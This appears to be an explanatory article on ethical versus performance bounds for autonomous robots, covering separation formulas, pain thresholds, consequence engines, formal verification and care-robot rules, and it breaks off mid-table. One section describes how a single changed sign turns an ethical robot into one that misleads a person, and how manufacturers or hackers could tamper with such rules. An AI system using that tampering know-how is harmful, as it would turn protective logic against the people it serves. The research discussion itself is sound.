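# Ethical Performance Bounds for Autonomous Robots and How They Differ from Conventional Performance Bounds

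## What an ethical bound is and how it differs from a performance bound

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses at least some of its actions without a person steering each one. Most of the limits engineers put on such robots are performance bounds, which concern how well or how safely the robot does its job. Examples are a top speed, a maximum contact force and a tolerable rate of errors. An ethical bound limits the robot's conduct because of what its makers and users owe to people, such as respect for their consent and privacy, or a fair share of the risk. The phrase "ethical performance bound" has no settled definition. Most researchers write about ethical constraints, normative requirements or ethical performance instead, and they do not always mean the same thing.

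A robot can satisfy an ethical bound and violate a performance bound, or the reverse, even though the two can look identical when written down. In one military benchmark, for example, a drone flew its task well but failed around bystanders.

### A conventional bound in numbers

Take an industrial arm that shares a factory floor with workers and has no fence around it. It has to stop before anybody reaches it, so engineers calculate a protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which the robot may keep moving as it is. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula:

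S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is the distance the robot covers while it reacts, and S_s is the distance it covers while braking. C allows for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s. The arm moves at 0.5 m/s, needs 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to stop, and travels 0.08 m while stopping. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m in those 0.4 s. The robot covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m while reacting, plus 0.08 m while stopping. The total is 0.77 m before allowances. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) allows 0.08 m for intrusion and 0.02 m for each of the two position errors. Adding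 these brings the total to 0.89 m.

More than four-fifths of the 0.77 m comes from the person's walking, so the result depends mostly on the assumed walking speed. The 1.6 m/s used here is a default for when the real speed isn't measured. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give it for gaps above half a metre and 2.0 m/s for smaller gaps. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* assumes only 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. Using that speed here would halve the distance attributed to walking.

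The arm can slow down at the boundary instead of stopping. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) converts the required distance into a speed limit that falls as the person approaches. If the arm in the example brakes at a constant rate of about 1.67 m/s², it may move at 0.5 m/s when the person is 0.77 m away, at roughly 0.38 m/s at 0.6 m, and at 0.21 m/s at 0.4 m, and it must be stationary at 0.16 m.

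The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. ISO revised its main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the separation formulas are now in Annex L of Part 2, which is normative, meaning binding on anyone who claims to meet the standard. The limits on contact force and pressure are in Annex M, which is only informative, although the main text refers to it and requires firms that install robots to measure contact forces. The standard covers only workplaces that are closed to the public and where the people present are working adults, and it excludes healthcare, household products and service robots that the public can approach (ISO, 2025).

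### What the distance leaves open

Suppose a mobile robot with the same arm and sensors works in the home of an old man, who tells it to stay out of his bedroom. It goes in anyway, but stays 0.9 m away from him and touches nothing. The robot satisfies the separation formula, which has no term for his instruction. The formula also doesn't determine whether the robot may film him or tell his daughter that he has stopped taking his tablets.

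Keeping the distance more reliably can even make the filming question harder. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a camera box that tracks the people in a robot cell, combines their positions over time into heat maps, and uses these to propose new safety zones. It compares the old and new zones by cost, cycle time and use of space. This is sensible engineering in a factory, but the same kind of heat map in a bedroom would record how often a man gets up at night.

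In *EHAZOP* (2024), participants looked for such problems in Ari, an assistive robot that monitors its user's face. They imagined a user who objected to any facial monitoring, one who got so used to the robot that they forgot it was watching, and one who lost the ability or the will to set up video calls because Ari now did it. A range sensor would not detect any of these problems. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that ISO 13482, the existing standard for personal care robots, lists hazards such as battery charging and robot motion, but no ethical ones. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) adds that the standard does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety.

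### The two bounds point by point

| | Keep the separation distance | Stay out of the bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| What the bound limits | A gap in metres at each moment | Entering a room, at any speed or distance |
| Where the threshold comes from | Walking speed, reaction time, braking | The resident's word, backed by law and custom |
| Who bears the cost of a breach | The worker, and then the employer | The resident, even if nothing visible goes wrong |
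| Exceptions | None in the formula | Part of the rule: "unless he calls for help" |
| Whether gains elsewhere can buy a breach | No, though designers trade margins against output | Not convenience; perhaps his life |
| Evidence of compliance | Measured distances, times and forces | A record of where the robot went, and a judgement on what he meant and whether he still means it |

Some of these rows need qualifying. On cost, the factory owner loses money by keeping the distance as well as by breaching it. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) reports a 15,000-second simulation in which a robot with a standard speed-limiting controller averaged 15% of its planned pace and finished 41 laps of its task, while one of the paper's alternatives finished 994. Accidents and lost output both appear in figures that the owner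 already keeps. An ethical breach often goes unrecorded, and it can improve the figures that are kept. For example, a care robot that ignores closed doors will deliver more tablets on time.

Exceptions work differently in the two kinds of bound. Industrial practice lets a robot come closer than the separation distance only by switching to another numerical bound. Bricher and Müller's system, for instance, slows the arm near a person until any collision would stay within the permitted force. An exception to an ethical rule depends instead on the reason for acting. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that even the judgement that murder is bad has exceptions, and they doubt that a list of things a robot must never do would serve machines any better than it serves people. They seem right about most of what a care robot does, but allowing exceptions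 makes the rules much harder to write, because somebody has to think of the exceptions beforehand.

### The same inequality with a different reason behind it

A planner is the software that picks a robot's next movements from the plans open to it. It gives each plan a score, say the minutes a delivery takes, and looks for the best. Write d(t) for the gap between robot and person at time t. The factory bound then becomes a condition on every plan:

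d(t) ≥ 0.77 m at all times

Suppose the old man softens, lets the robot into the bedroom, and tells it to keep three metres away from him. That is a condition too:

d(t) ≥ 3 m at all times

The mathematics is the same for both bounds, and a programmer could switch from one to the other by changing a single number. The bounds differ in what can change that number. An engineer can reduce the 0.77 m with better brakes or a faster sensor. Better brakes have no effect on the 3, but the old man can lower it just by saying so, and he can raise it again the next day without giving a reason. The factory worker can't change the 0.77 m this way, because the formula contains no term for what the worker wants.

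Both conditions are hard constraints, so the planner rejects any plan that fails either one, whatever its other merits. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of attempts to program ethical behaviour, Nallur (2020) describes constraints as specifying what must not happen. Their advantage, according to Nallur, is that satisfying a constraint makes it mathematically certain that the forbidden state will never occur. The alternative is a cost term, a penalty that the planner adds to the plan's score. If each minute of delay adds one point and each metre inside the old man's three-metre circle adds five, a short cut that passes him at one metre intrudes by two metres and adds ten points. The robot will take that short cut if the detour takes twelve minutes longer. If the penalty is raised to seven points a metre, the short cut adds fourteen points, so the robot will accept a twelve-minute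 delay but not a fifteen-minute one. A long enough delay will outweigh any finite penalty.

Real controllers mix cost terms and constraints. Parma and colleagues built one that minimises a weighted sum of position and speed errors, subject to an inequality constraint on separation distance. The controller predicts the smallest gap that would occur if the robot braked now, subtracts a minimum of 0.25 m, and calls the result h. It then accepts only commands that keep h from falling faster than a fixed multiple of h. As h approaches zero, its permitted rate of fall does too, so in the model the gap never shrinks below the minimum. Yet they chose the controller's settings with an automatic search that weighed pace, tracking error and safety violations together, so a constraint that is hard inside the controller can still depend on a trade-off made during design.

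When no plan satisfies every constraint, Parma and colleagues' controller brakes as hard as it can. That is surely right for a factory arm, but for a care robot beside a man who has fallen, stopping may be the worst plan available. Charisi and colleagues describe a different fallback, which some of them had built earlier. The designers rank principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" in a strict order, and the robot chooses the plan that is least unethical by that ranking. This method can't guarantee that the robot breaks no principle, but it always gives the robot something to do, and the ranking makes explicit which principles take priority.

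### Pain as the overlap

Contact limits will not go neatly into either box. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, reconstruct how a limit on force turns into a limit on speed. Treat the moving part of the robot as a mass m_R, the body part it hits as a mass m_H, and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness k. If the robot arrives at speed v, the spring takes up energy of ½μv², where μ = m_R × m_H / (m_R + m_H). A spring under force F holds energy F²/2k. Set F to the largest force the body part may suffer, equate the two, and the result is

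v_max = F_max / √(μk)

For illustration, a robot mass of 6 kg and a body mass of 3 kg give μ = 2 kg. With a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, a force limit of 200 N allows the robot to move at up to 0.63 m/s, and a limit of 400 N allows up to 1.26 m/s. The decision about how much a collision may hurt therefore also determines how fast the robot can work.

Physics alone cannot determine where F_max should lie, because the answer depends on whether safety means only the absence of injury or also the absence of pain and discomfort, a question Zanella and colleagues raise. ISO chose the onset of pain. Its limits draw on data that include measurements from 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body. Because many of the existing limits rested on unverified figures from the literature, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) tested a further 112 volunteers at 28 places in *A Statistical Model to Determine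 Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. In the clamping tests, an operator turned a crank to press a metal or foam block against the body, and the volunteer released it with a hand switch once the pressure became slightly painful. In the impact tests, they swung a pendulum at the volunteer, a little faster each time.

Men's and women's thresholds differed in some parts of the body, so Behrens and colleagues offer a statistical model that gives a limit for any chosen percentile of a mixed workforce. Someone still has to choose the percentile. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* uses the third quartile, citing ISO/TS 15066 for the practice. At that force, three-quarters of the volunteers have already begun to feel pain. The same study found that pain started at lower values than the ISO limits. A limit set this way reflects when the hardier volunteers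 begin to feel pain, and was not set with a frail 85-year-old man in mind.

A contact limit has the form of a performance bound and is supported by the same kind of evidence, but its justification is entirely ethical. People should not have to endure pain so that a machine can work faster, and the standard is based on the pain of particular people.

### Are ethical bounds only further safety requirements?

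An ethical bound may just be a safety requirement that nobody has written yet. If a safety standard can put a number on pain, perhaps it can also put one on deception and loss of privacy. Existing safety practice supports this view. Engineers already list hazards, judge the risks and reduce them, and they have begun to extend this method. Himmelsbach and colleagues, for example, treat the psychological harm of threatening robot movements as a matter of operator safety.

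The fullest version of the idea is BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots from the British Standards Institution (BSI). *RoboTed* (Winfield and Winkle, 2020) describes it as almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics and quotes definitions from its 2016 edition, which BSI replaced in 2023. An ethical harm is "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm. An ethical risk is the probability that the harm occurs, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. These definitions keep the structure of ordinary risk assessment but widen what counts as harm. The standard lists 20 hazards, including deception and addiction. Because it offers guidance and sets no requirements, a manufacturer cannot pass or fail it as a robot arm can pass or fail a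 force test.

Winfield and Winkle tried the method on RoboTed, an imaginary robot teddy bear with cameras for eyes and an internet connection. RoboTed recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories and sings. Parents can also use it to mind a child from elsewhere, watching, listening and speaking through the bear. A conventional assessment turns up little more than that somebody might trip over the bear or its battery might overheat.

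The ethical hazards are worse. A child may play with RoboTed obsessively and neglect her family, a risk Winfield and Winkle rate as medium. They suggest that the bear should sometimes need to sleep. She may believe that the bear has feelings for her, so its chatbot should avoid phrases like "I like you". She may also tell the bear a secret without knowing that her parents are listening through it. Winfield and Winkle rate that risk as high and propose that the bear speak in its own voice only when no parent is on the line. The parents may come to rely on the bear to mind the child. Winfield and Winkle found no adequate fix for that risk and recommended removing the child-minder function.

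The remedies differ in kind. The bear's bedtime is set in minutes and is as measurable as a speed limit, although the reason for it is a child's attachment to her family. Removing the child minder works like a hard constraint, since it can't be restored for the parents' convenience, however great. Some remedies may also conflict. The assessment calls for personal data sent to the cloud to be deleted immediately, but also for a data logger inside the bear that keeps the last few hours for accident investigations. Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that the method is subjective, that it may miss hazards, and that there are no agreed measures for things like excessive trust.

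Treating ethics as an extension of safety is useful in practice, because without the exercise the child minder would have stayed in. But it has at least two problems as an explanation of why ethical bounds hold. Suppose a robot films the old man against his wishes, nobody ever watches the recording, and the robot wipes it overnight. The probability of harm to anyone's well-being is close to zero, yet he has still been wronged. A defender can reply that ignoring his wishes is itself a harm, but this makes the view true by definition and leaves the assessor no frequency or severity to estimate.

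The other problem, as Zanella and colleagues remark, is that a robot could trivially meet the safety standards by staying switched off. An ethical bound can require the robot to act. If the old man has agreed that the robot should call for help when he falls, a robot that is switched off on the night he falls violates that bound, even if its safety record is perfect.

BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) reverses this relation by treating physical hazards as implying ethical hazards, and safety features as part of ethical design. On that reading, safety is the part of ethics for which engineers already have good instruments. This view is more convincing, and it also explains why pain limits looked so much like both safety limits and ethical limits.

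### Checking that a robot keeps a bound

Whatever the reason for a bound, someone has to check whether the robot keeps it. Charisi and colleagues say that designers, users and regulators all need assurance that it does. Testing gives some assurance, but only about the situations tested.

Formal verification aims to cover every possible case. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and a precise property, such as "the robot is never in the bedroom without permission, unless the resident has called for help", then proves that the model has the property or finds that it does not. Nallur notes that after a successful proof, any deviation counts as a correctable engineering mistake. The proof is about the model, so it is only as good as the match between the model and the real robot in the house. Verification also requires an exact statement of the property, and nobody has one for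 "treat him with dignity".

Model checking is a form of formal verification in which a program searches every state that a model can reach. A simple model of a home robot might track three facts: whether the robot is in the hall or the bedroom, whether it has permission to be in the bedroom, and whether there is a call for help. Together these give eight states. If the designers program the robot to enter only with permission or after a call, the model checker can still find a breach. The robot enters with permission, the resident changes his mind, and the robot is then in the bedroom without permission, even though it followed its rule. This happens because the designers wrote no rule about leaving. Real models have millions of states, and the search is useful because it finds sequences like this that nobody thought to test.

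Researchers have also applied model checking to ethical choices. In one study that Nallur describes, they used it to verify that an autonomous aircraft always selected a plan that broke none of its ethical principles, or as few as possible if it had to break some. Nallur objects that such a proof assumes the designers foresaw the context in which the aircraft would fly.

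## A laboratory robot that predicts harm and steps in

Designers have less to foresee if the robot predicts, as it runs, where each of its possible actions would lead. A team at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a small robot that did this. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a hypothetical case in which a robot and a person are both heading for a hole deep enough to hurt either of them. A robot that protects only itself and keeps clear of people would stop or steer away, and the person would fall in. Winfield and colleagues wanted a robot that would block the person's path to prevent the fall.

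This bound requires the robot to act, as does the duty to call for help when the old man falls. It also conflicts with the separation distance, because the robot has to move towards the person to protect her.

### Predicting, scoring and choosing

The team called its mechanism a consequence engine, a simulator that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. In a later talk, Winfield (2025) lists its parts as a model of the world, a model of the robot and of others nearby, and an exact copy of the robot's controller. The copy makes the simulated robot react as the real one would.

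The engine starts from everyone's current position and heading. It simulates one possible action, records what happens to the robot and to the person, and repeats this for every other action. It then converts each outcome into a danger score, where 0 is safe, 4 is a low-speed collision and 10 is a fall into the hole. Winfield and colleagues give these scores for four actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
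|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that leaves the person in the least danger. Her scores here are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot goes right and bumps into her, despite its own score of 4 for that move. If she were walking away from the hole, all her scores would be 0 and the robot would turn left or stand still. It would do the same if she were certain to fall, because all her scores would be 10.

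Winfield and colleagues noticed that the rule resembles part of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. The engine does not take orders into account, so it covers only the first and third laws.

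The team did not claim that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who was willing to call it ethical in a limited sense. She reasoned that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so the robot attends to one kind of moral consideration, even if it cannot pick the right action all things considered. That seems fair, but the robot's scores leave out other kinds of moral consideration. For example, a person who has told the robot to keep away gets the same scores as anyone else.

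### Three trials

The team tested the engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. Robot A had the engine. Robot H stood in for the person and could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, a virtual 60 cm square in a 220 by 180 cm arena. A tracking system supplied the positions, and the simulator ran on a laptop because A's own computer lacked the capacity to run it.

The engine began a new round of simulations every half second. The simulator ran at about 600 times real speed, so it could simulate 300 seconds in that time. Each simulation covered the next 10 seconds, so A could compare about 30 possible moves before the next update.

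In the first trial, A drove alone towards a goal on the far side of the hole and avoided the hole every time. In the second, H drove straight at the hole. A left its route and cut across in front of H, which triggered H's obstacle avoidance and made it swerve. A then carried on to its goal. This worked in every run, but it depended on H swerving, and a person in a hurry might not swerve for a robot.

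The third trial added another stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. A saved at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs and both in 9%. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that A saved one in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14.

In those 14 runs A had time to save one of them, but it set off towards one robot, turned towards the other, and reached neither. The engine did not store its last choice, so a slight change in position could reverse the decision half a second later. The successes were partly luck, because small differences in the robots' starting times and positions broke the tie.

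The team had considered adding a rule for choosing between H and H2, but left it out because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. That is a good reason for not deciding whom to save, but it doesn't justify letting A switch back and forth between them. A coin toss followed by a commitment would have favoured neither robot and would probably have saved one of them nearly every time. A reader of Winfield's blog quoted an earlier version of this idea from Asimov's *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot facing an exact tie picks at random and then sticks to its choice. A's ethical rule was the same in the 14 failures as in the 19 successes, but A lacked an ordinary performance bound on how often it could change target.

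### Rebuilding the engine so that a program could check it

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, asked whether the engine would always select the most ethical action available, which no number of trials could show. The 2014 program made this hard to check because it mixed ethics with steering. It gave each move a score that combined closeness to the goal with danger to each robot, then chose the move with the highest score. These weighted terms reproduced the strict rule only because the team had chosen suitable weights.

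Dennis and colleagues rewrote the engine as a declarative agent, a program in which the designer states facts and priorities and the system derives the choice from them. The designer supplies a severity for each outcome and an order of precedence, with humans ahead of robots. Write s_h(a) for the total severity of action a for actor h. From a set of actions A, the engine keeps

best(h, A) = {a in A : s_h(a) ≤ s_h(a′) for every a′ in A}

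It applies this filter for humans first, then for robots on the actions that remain. Finally, it chooses among the actions still left by an ordinary measure of performance, the distance to the goal. With the scores in the table above, the human filter leaves only "ahead and right", so the robot's safety and progress do not affect the choice.

The team then used a model checker on a simplified version of the experiment, a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square in one step, and at each step each of the two "humans" had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person. It did prove that a person never fell in if the robot registered the danger to that person and had a safe path to them.

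A further calculation showed that one human never fell into the hole and the second fell in with probability 0.71875. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the closest point to its goal that it could safely reach, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human. The engine simulated only one action at a time and nobody was yet in danger, so it predicted no harm from moving to the corner.

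To test the engine separately from this crude world, Dennis and colleagues replaced the simulator with an environment that supplied every possible prediction. The engine chose among four unnamed actions, each of which could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four. The team used the checker to go through them all and proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. They proved similar properties for the other outcomes.

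The proof requires a simulator to return outcomes for each action but does not require those outcomes to be correct. The 2014 simulator modelled H as continuing in a straight line at its current speed. If H had turned, the engine could still have satisfied the property by choosing correctly based on wrong predictions.

### The least bad option as a property

Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot never selects an action when a less bad one is available. This property suits a model checker because a robot can satisfy it in every situation, including those where it can't prevent a fall. The property "nobody ever falls in" is false if even one such situation exists.

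*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) applied the same idea to an uncrewed aircraft. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes an emergency landing in which the aircraft might have up to four options: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The aircraft's principles ranked harm to people as worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to itself and damage to property. The researchers checked every combination of options to confirm, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only when no empty field was available.

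The property's weakness is that it depends on the list of options. A robot whose only option is to stand still satisfies it even if the person walks into the hole. Someone also has to make sure that the robot generates options worth ranking.

### An ethical layer with Asimov's laws in order

*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a separate ethical layer between the software that proposes tasks and the software that moves the robot. A simulation module predicts the result of each proposed task. If every task would let the person come too close to danger, a planner adds three more, each sending the robot to a point on the person's path where it could step in. A decision module then ranks the options, and a recorder called an ethical black box logs the predictions, the rules applied and the choice.

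The decision module compares options first by how near they bring the person to danger, then by how well they carry out any command, and then by the robot's own safety, following the order of Asimov's laws. Bremner and colleagues used these laws as a test code because they are simple and well known, but said that the laws are not viable for real robots.

The team ran its experiments with two NAOs, humanoid robots about 60 cm tall, one of which played the person. The arena held a "dangerous" object and a safe one. When the ethical robot's own controller sent it to the dangerous object, it went to the safe one instead. When the person ordered it to the dangerous object, it obeyed. When the person walked towards danger, the robot intercepted them, even though this took it inside its own safety limit. When the person gave the order and then also walked towards danger, the robot intercepted them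 first and obeyed afterwards. Each result comes from one demonstration that the team considered typical of several.

A fifth experiment added a tie-breaker that favoured interception points where the robot could wait longest, because arriving early leaves room for timing errors. To fit this into the arena, the team halved the radius that counted as dangerous, from 1 m to 0.5 m. The robot then stopped the person much closer to the dangerous object than before, although it still followed Asimov's laws in the same order. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds like these encode part of the robot's ethics, and argue that the way the program labels and uses them lets people see their effect.

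To verify the robot's choices, the model checker tried every possible result of comparing its options. For the third law, for example, it checked that the robot selects the option more dangerous to itself only if the alternative is worse for the person or for obeying the order. With two options, the model had 1,192 states, and each law took under a minute to check. With three, the team stopped the check after a week without a result. It then assumed that the rankings were consistent, so that if option 1 beats option 2 and option 2 beats option 3, option 1 also beats option 3. This cut the model to 1,708,076 states, and each law took between 64 and 76 hours to check.

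Bremner and colleagues considered three options enough because the planner adds three. In the rescue experiments, though, the robot ranked five options: the two objects and the three interception points. The extra options should make no difference if the ranking is consistent, but the checker's search did not cover this.

### One changed line of code

A robot that can predict what will hurt someone can also use the prediction to hurt them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. They used two NAO robots and replaced the cups with two buttons on the floor. One robot stood in for the human player and headed for a button without information about which was correct. The other, the player's assistant, had the answer. It could do nothing, go to either button itself,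 or point to either one, and its software was written on the assumption that the player would follow its advice.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) give the scoring formula in an earlier version of the paper. For each action the software predicts how far, in metres, a player will end up from the wrong button. Call this distance d. The player's score is

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A player standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one a metre away scores almost 1. The assistant takes the action with the highest value, and the three versions of the robot differ only in which value that is:

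- The ethical robot uses the human's score. It waved her towards the correct button when she was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise left her alone.
- The competitive robot uses its own score. It went to the correct button itself, whatever she was doing, and could block her way.
- The aggressive robot uses the human's score with a minus sign. It pointed her to the wrong button when she was heading for the correct one, and did nothing when she was already going wrong.

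Vanderelst and Winfield worry about three kinds of tampering. A manufacturer could secretly add behaviour that exploits customers, a user or technician could choose bad settings, and a hacker could rewrite the rules of a whole fleet of cars. They argue that explicit ethical rules make a robot uniquely vulnerable because a few rules govern so much of its behaviour. In 2016 they still advocated ethical robots, backed by legislation, but by 2018 they had serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. Winfield says in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018) that he had changed his mind.

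The experiment shows that the change is easy to make, but not that a robot without an ethical layer would be safer. The assistant was dangerous because it could predict what the player would do, and a car needs much the same ability to avoid pedestrians. A car with no explicit ethics may still have a penalty for hitting people somewhere in its planner, and reversing the sign of that penalty would be at least as bad. Scattering the bound through the controller would make it harder for both attackers and inspectors to find.

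Bremner and colleagues argue for keeping the robot's ethical reasoning in a separate layer. Engineers can verify that layer without verifying the rest of the robot, and investigators can use its log to find out why the robot chose an action. A reversed sign in the layer would violate the least-bad property, and repeating the verification would detect the violation. The maker should therefore treat the proof as invalid after any edit until somebody reruns it. This wouldn't stop an attacker who changes the robot after the check, and Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that encryption would deter the most determined attackers.

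The proposed remedy for bad settings is to have no settings that users or technicians can change. This works for the priority of people over robots, but not for the old man's rule about his bedroom, which he should be able to change. A home robot needs a fixed order of priorities and a separate list of instructions that its user can edit.

Designers also have to decide what the robot does when it can't confirm that its ethical rules are genuine. In the 2016 version of the paper it shuts down, while in the 2018 version it carries on without those rules. Either choice could leave a man lying on the floor without help, because the first robot can't call for help and the second no longer has a rule requiring it to.

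### Work since 2024

Dennis and Fisher have since examined a different failure, in which software applies its ethical theory correctly but the result is absurd. Their example is a smart home programmed with the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers gave a value of −1 to having the lights on, because this uses electricity, and +10 to people being safe. Then they simulated a fire at night, when the residents needed the lights on to see their way out. Because turning on the lights counted as a bad means to a good end, the software ruled out evacuation.

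Dennis and Fisher think approval by the people affected is not enough, because anyone shown those values would probably have approved them. They want researchers to check both that the program follows its theory and that the theory gives the right answer in particular scenarios, such as a fire at any hour. They note that their proof for the Asimov robot did not establish that its priorities matched anyone's values. The smart home's builders could not at first agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further effect of the lights, so that this bad consequence is no longer the means of getting people out.

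*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) observes that consequence engines and similar designs judge single actions or short plans. It proposes keeping a running total, called mechanical guilt, of how far a robot's behaviour has strayed over time. This total would not have kept the grid robot out of its corner, because moving there broke no rule at the time. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) focuses on the inputs instead, combining learned perception with explicit rules for robot arms.

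Winfield has concentrated on what happens after something goes wrong. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out an accident involving a wearable robot. Other volunteers investigated by interviewing the victim and witnesses and comparing their accounts with the data in the robot's ethical black box.

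## A home-care robot whose rules were checked for conflicts

The Bristol robots followed one short, ranked list of priorities. A home-care robot needs many more rules, about curtains, meals, falls and phone calls, and the carers, lawyers and engineers who write them can contradict each other without noticing. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) sets out a five-stage process for writing such rules and finding the contradictions before the robot enters a home. Its example is the prototype from the ALMI project (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction), a mobile robot with an arm. The robot helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta, and it calls for help if the person falls or a fire starts.

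The robot's rules are SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. Each has the form "when X then do Y, unless Z". The "unless" part, called a defeater, cancels Y or replaces it with another response if Z holds.

### From a principle to a rule

In the first stage, the designers list what the robot can sense and do. Calinescu and colleagues divide these capabilities into events and measures. Events, such as a fall or an emergency call, happen at an instant. Measures, such as whether the user is busy or agrees to a call, are values the robot can read whenever it needs to. Some capabilities raise ethical questions. For example, a camera that recognises a fall also films the user and her visitors. Principles can also create a need for capabilities, so a robot that can tell when someone is unwell should have some way of fetching help.

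The second stage turns principles into rules, using a method that Townsend, Paterson and colleagues developed in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (2022). A group of stakeholders, such as users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers, starts from general principles like autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm. The group gives each principle a proxy that the robot can act on. For autonomy, the proxy is assent. The group then matches the proxy to a capability, in this case voice recognition, and writes a first rule. Next, it looks for situations where following that rule would cause harm and adds a defeater for each one.

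Townsend and colleagues try this with a robot that helps people dress. Their first rule is that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. This respects her autonomy but may expose her to the street, so they add an exception that puts her privacy above her autonomy. If she is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why. The refusal may upset her, so they add a second exception that puts relieving her distress above her privacy. If she is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains even though she is undressed.

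Under the finished rule, a half-dressed user who calmly asks for daylight doesn't get it, but one who becomes very upset does. The privacy at stake is mostly the user's own, so a competent adult could reasonably expect a calm request to be enough. A consistency checker would not flag this problem, because the rule is consistent.

Townsend and colleagues do not claim that their rules are complete, and they warn that privacy rules capture only some features of privacy. They start from seven duties that the philosopher W. D. Ross listed, add principles from law and AI ethics guidelines, and leave them unranked. The stakeholders judge which principle matters most in each setting, and some disagreements may remain. Because someone can always think of another exception, the group stops when further refinement would no longer add confidence.

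Treating autonomy as assent also leaves out part of what autonomy means, and relying on a speech recogniser to detect assent leaves out still more. ALMI's users have cognitive impairments, and a person who has just hit her head may say no without understanding the question.

### ALMI's three sample rules

Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for the robot:

- **R1.** At mealtime, the robot tells the user within 10 minutes. If she is busy, it reminds her later.
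- **R2.** When a smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls emergency support within two minutes.
- **R3.** When the robot finds a person on the floor, it calls emergency support within four minutes. If the person does not assent, it must not call for four minutes.

The ban in R3 has a time limit because the rule language requires one. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, explain that a ban without a limit would disable a capability permanently. When five experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology tried the language, this requirement was the main restriction they discussed. Somebody therefore has to turn "Don't call anyone until I say so" into a ban lasting a set number of minutes.

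### A fall, then a smoke alarm

The third stage checks the rules against each other. Suppose a person falls and refuses help, and a smoke alarm sounds one minute later:

| Minute | Event | Effect of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person falls and refuses help | R3 forbids a call until minute 4 |
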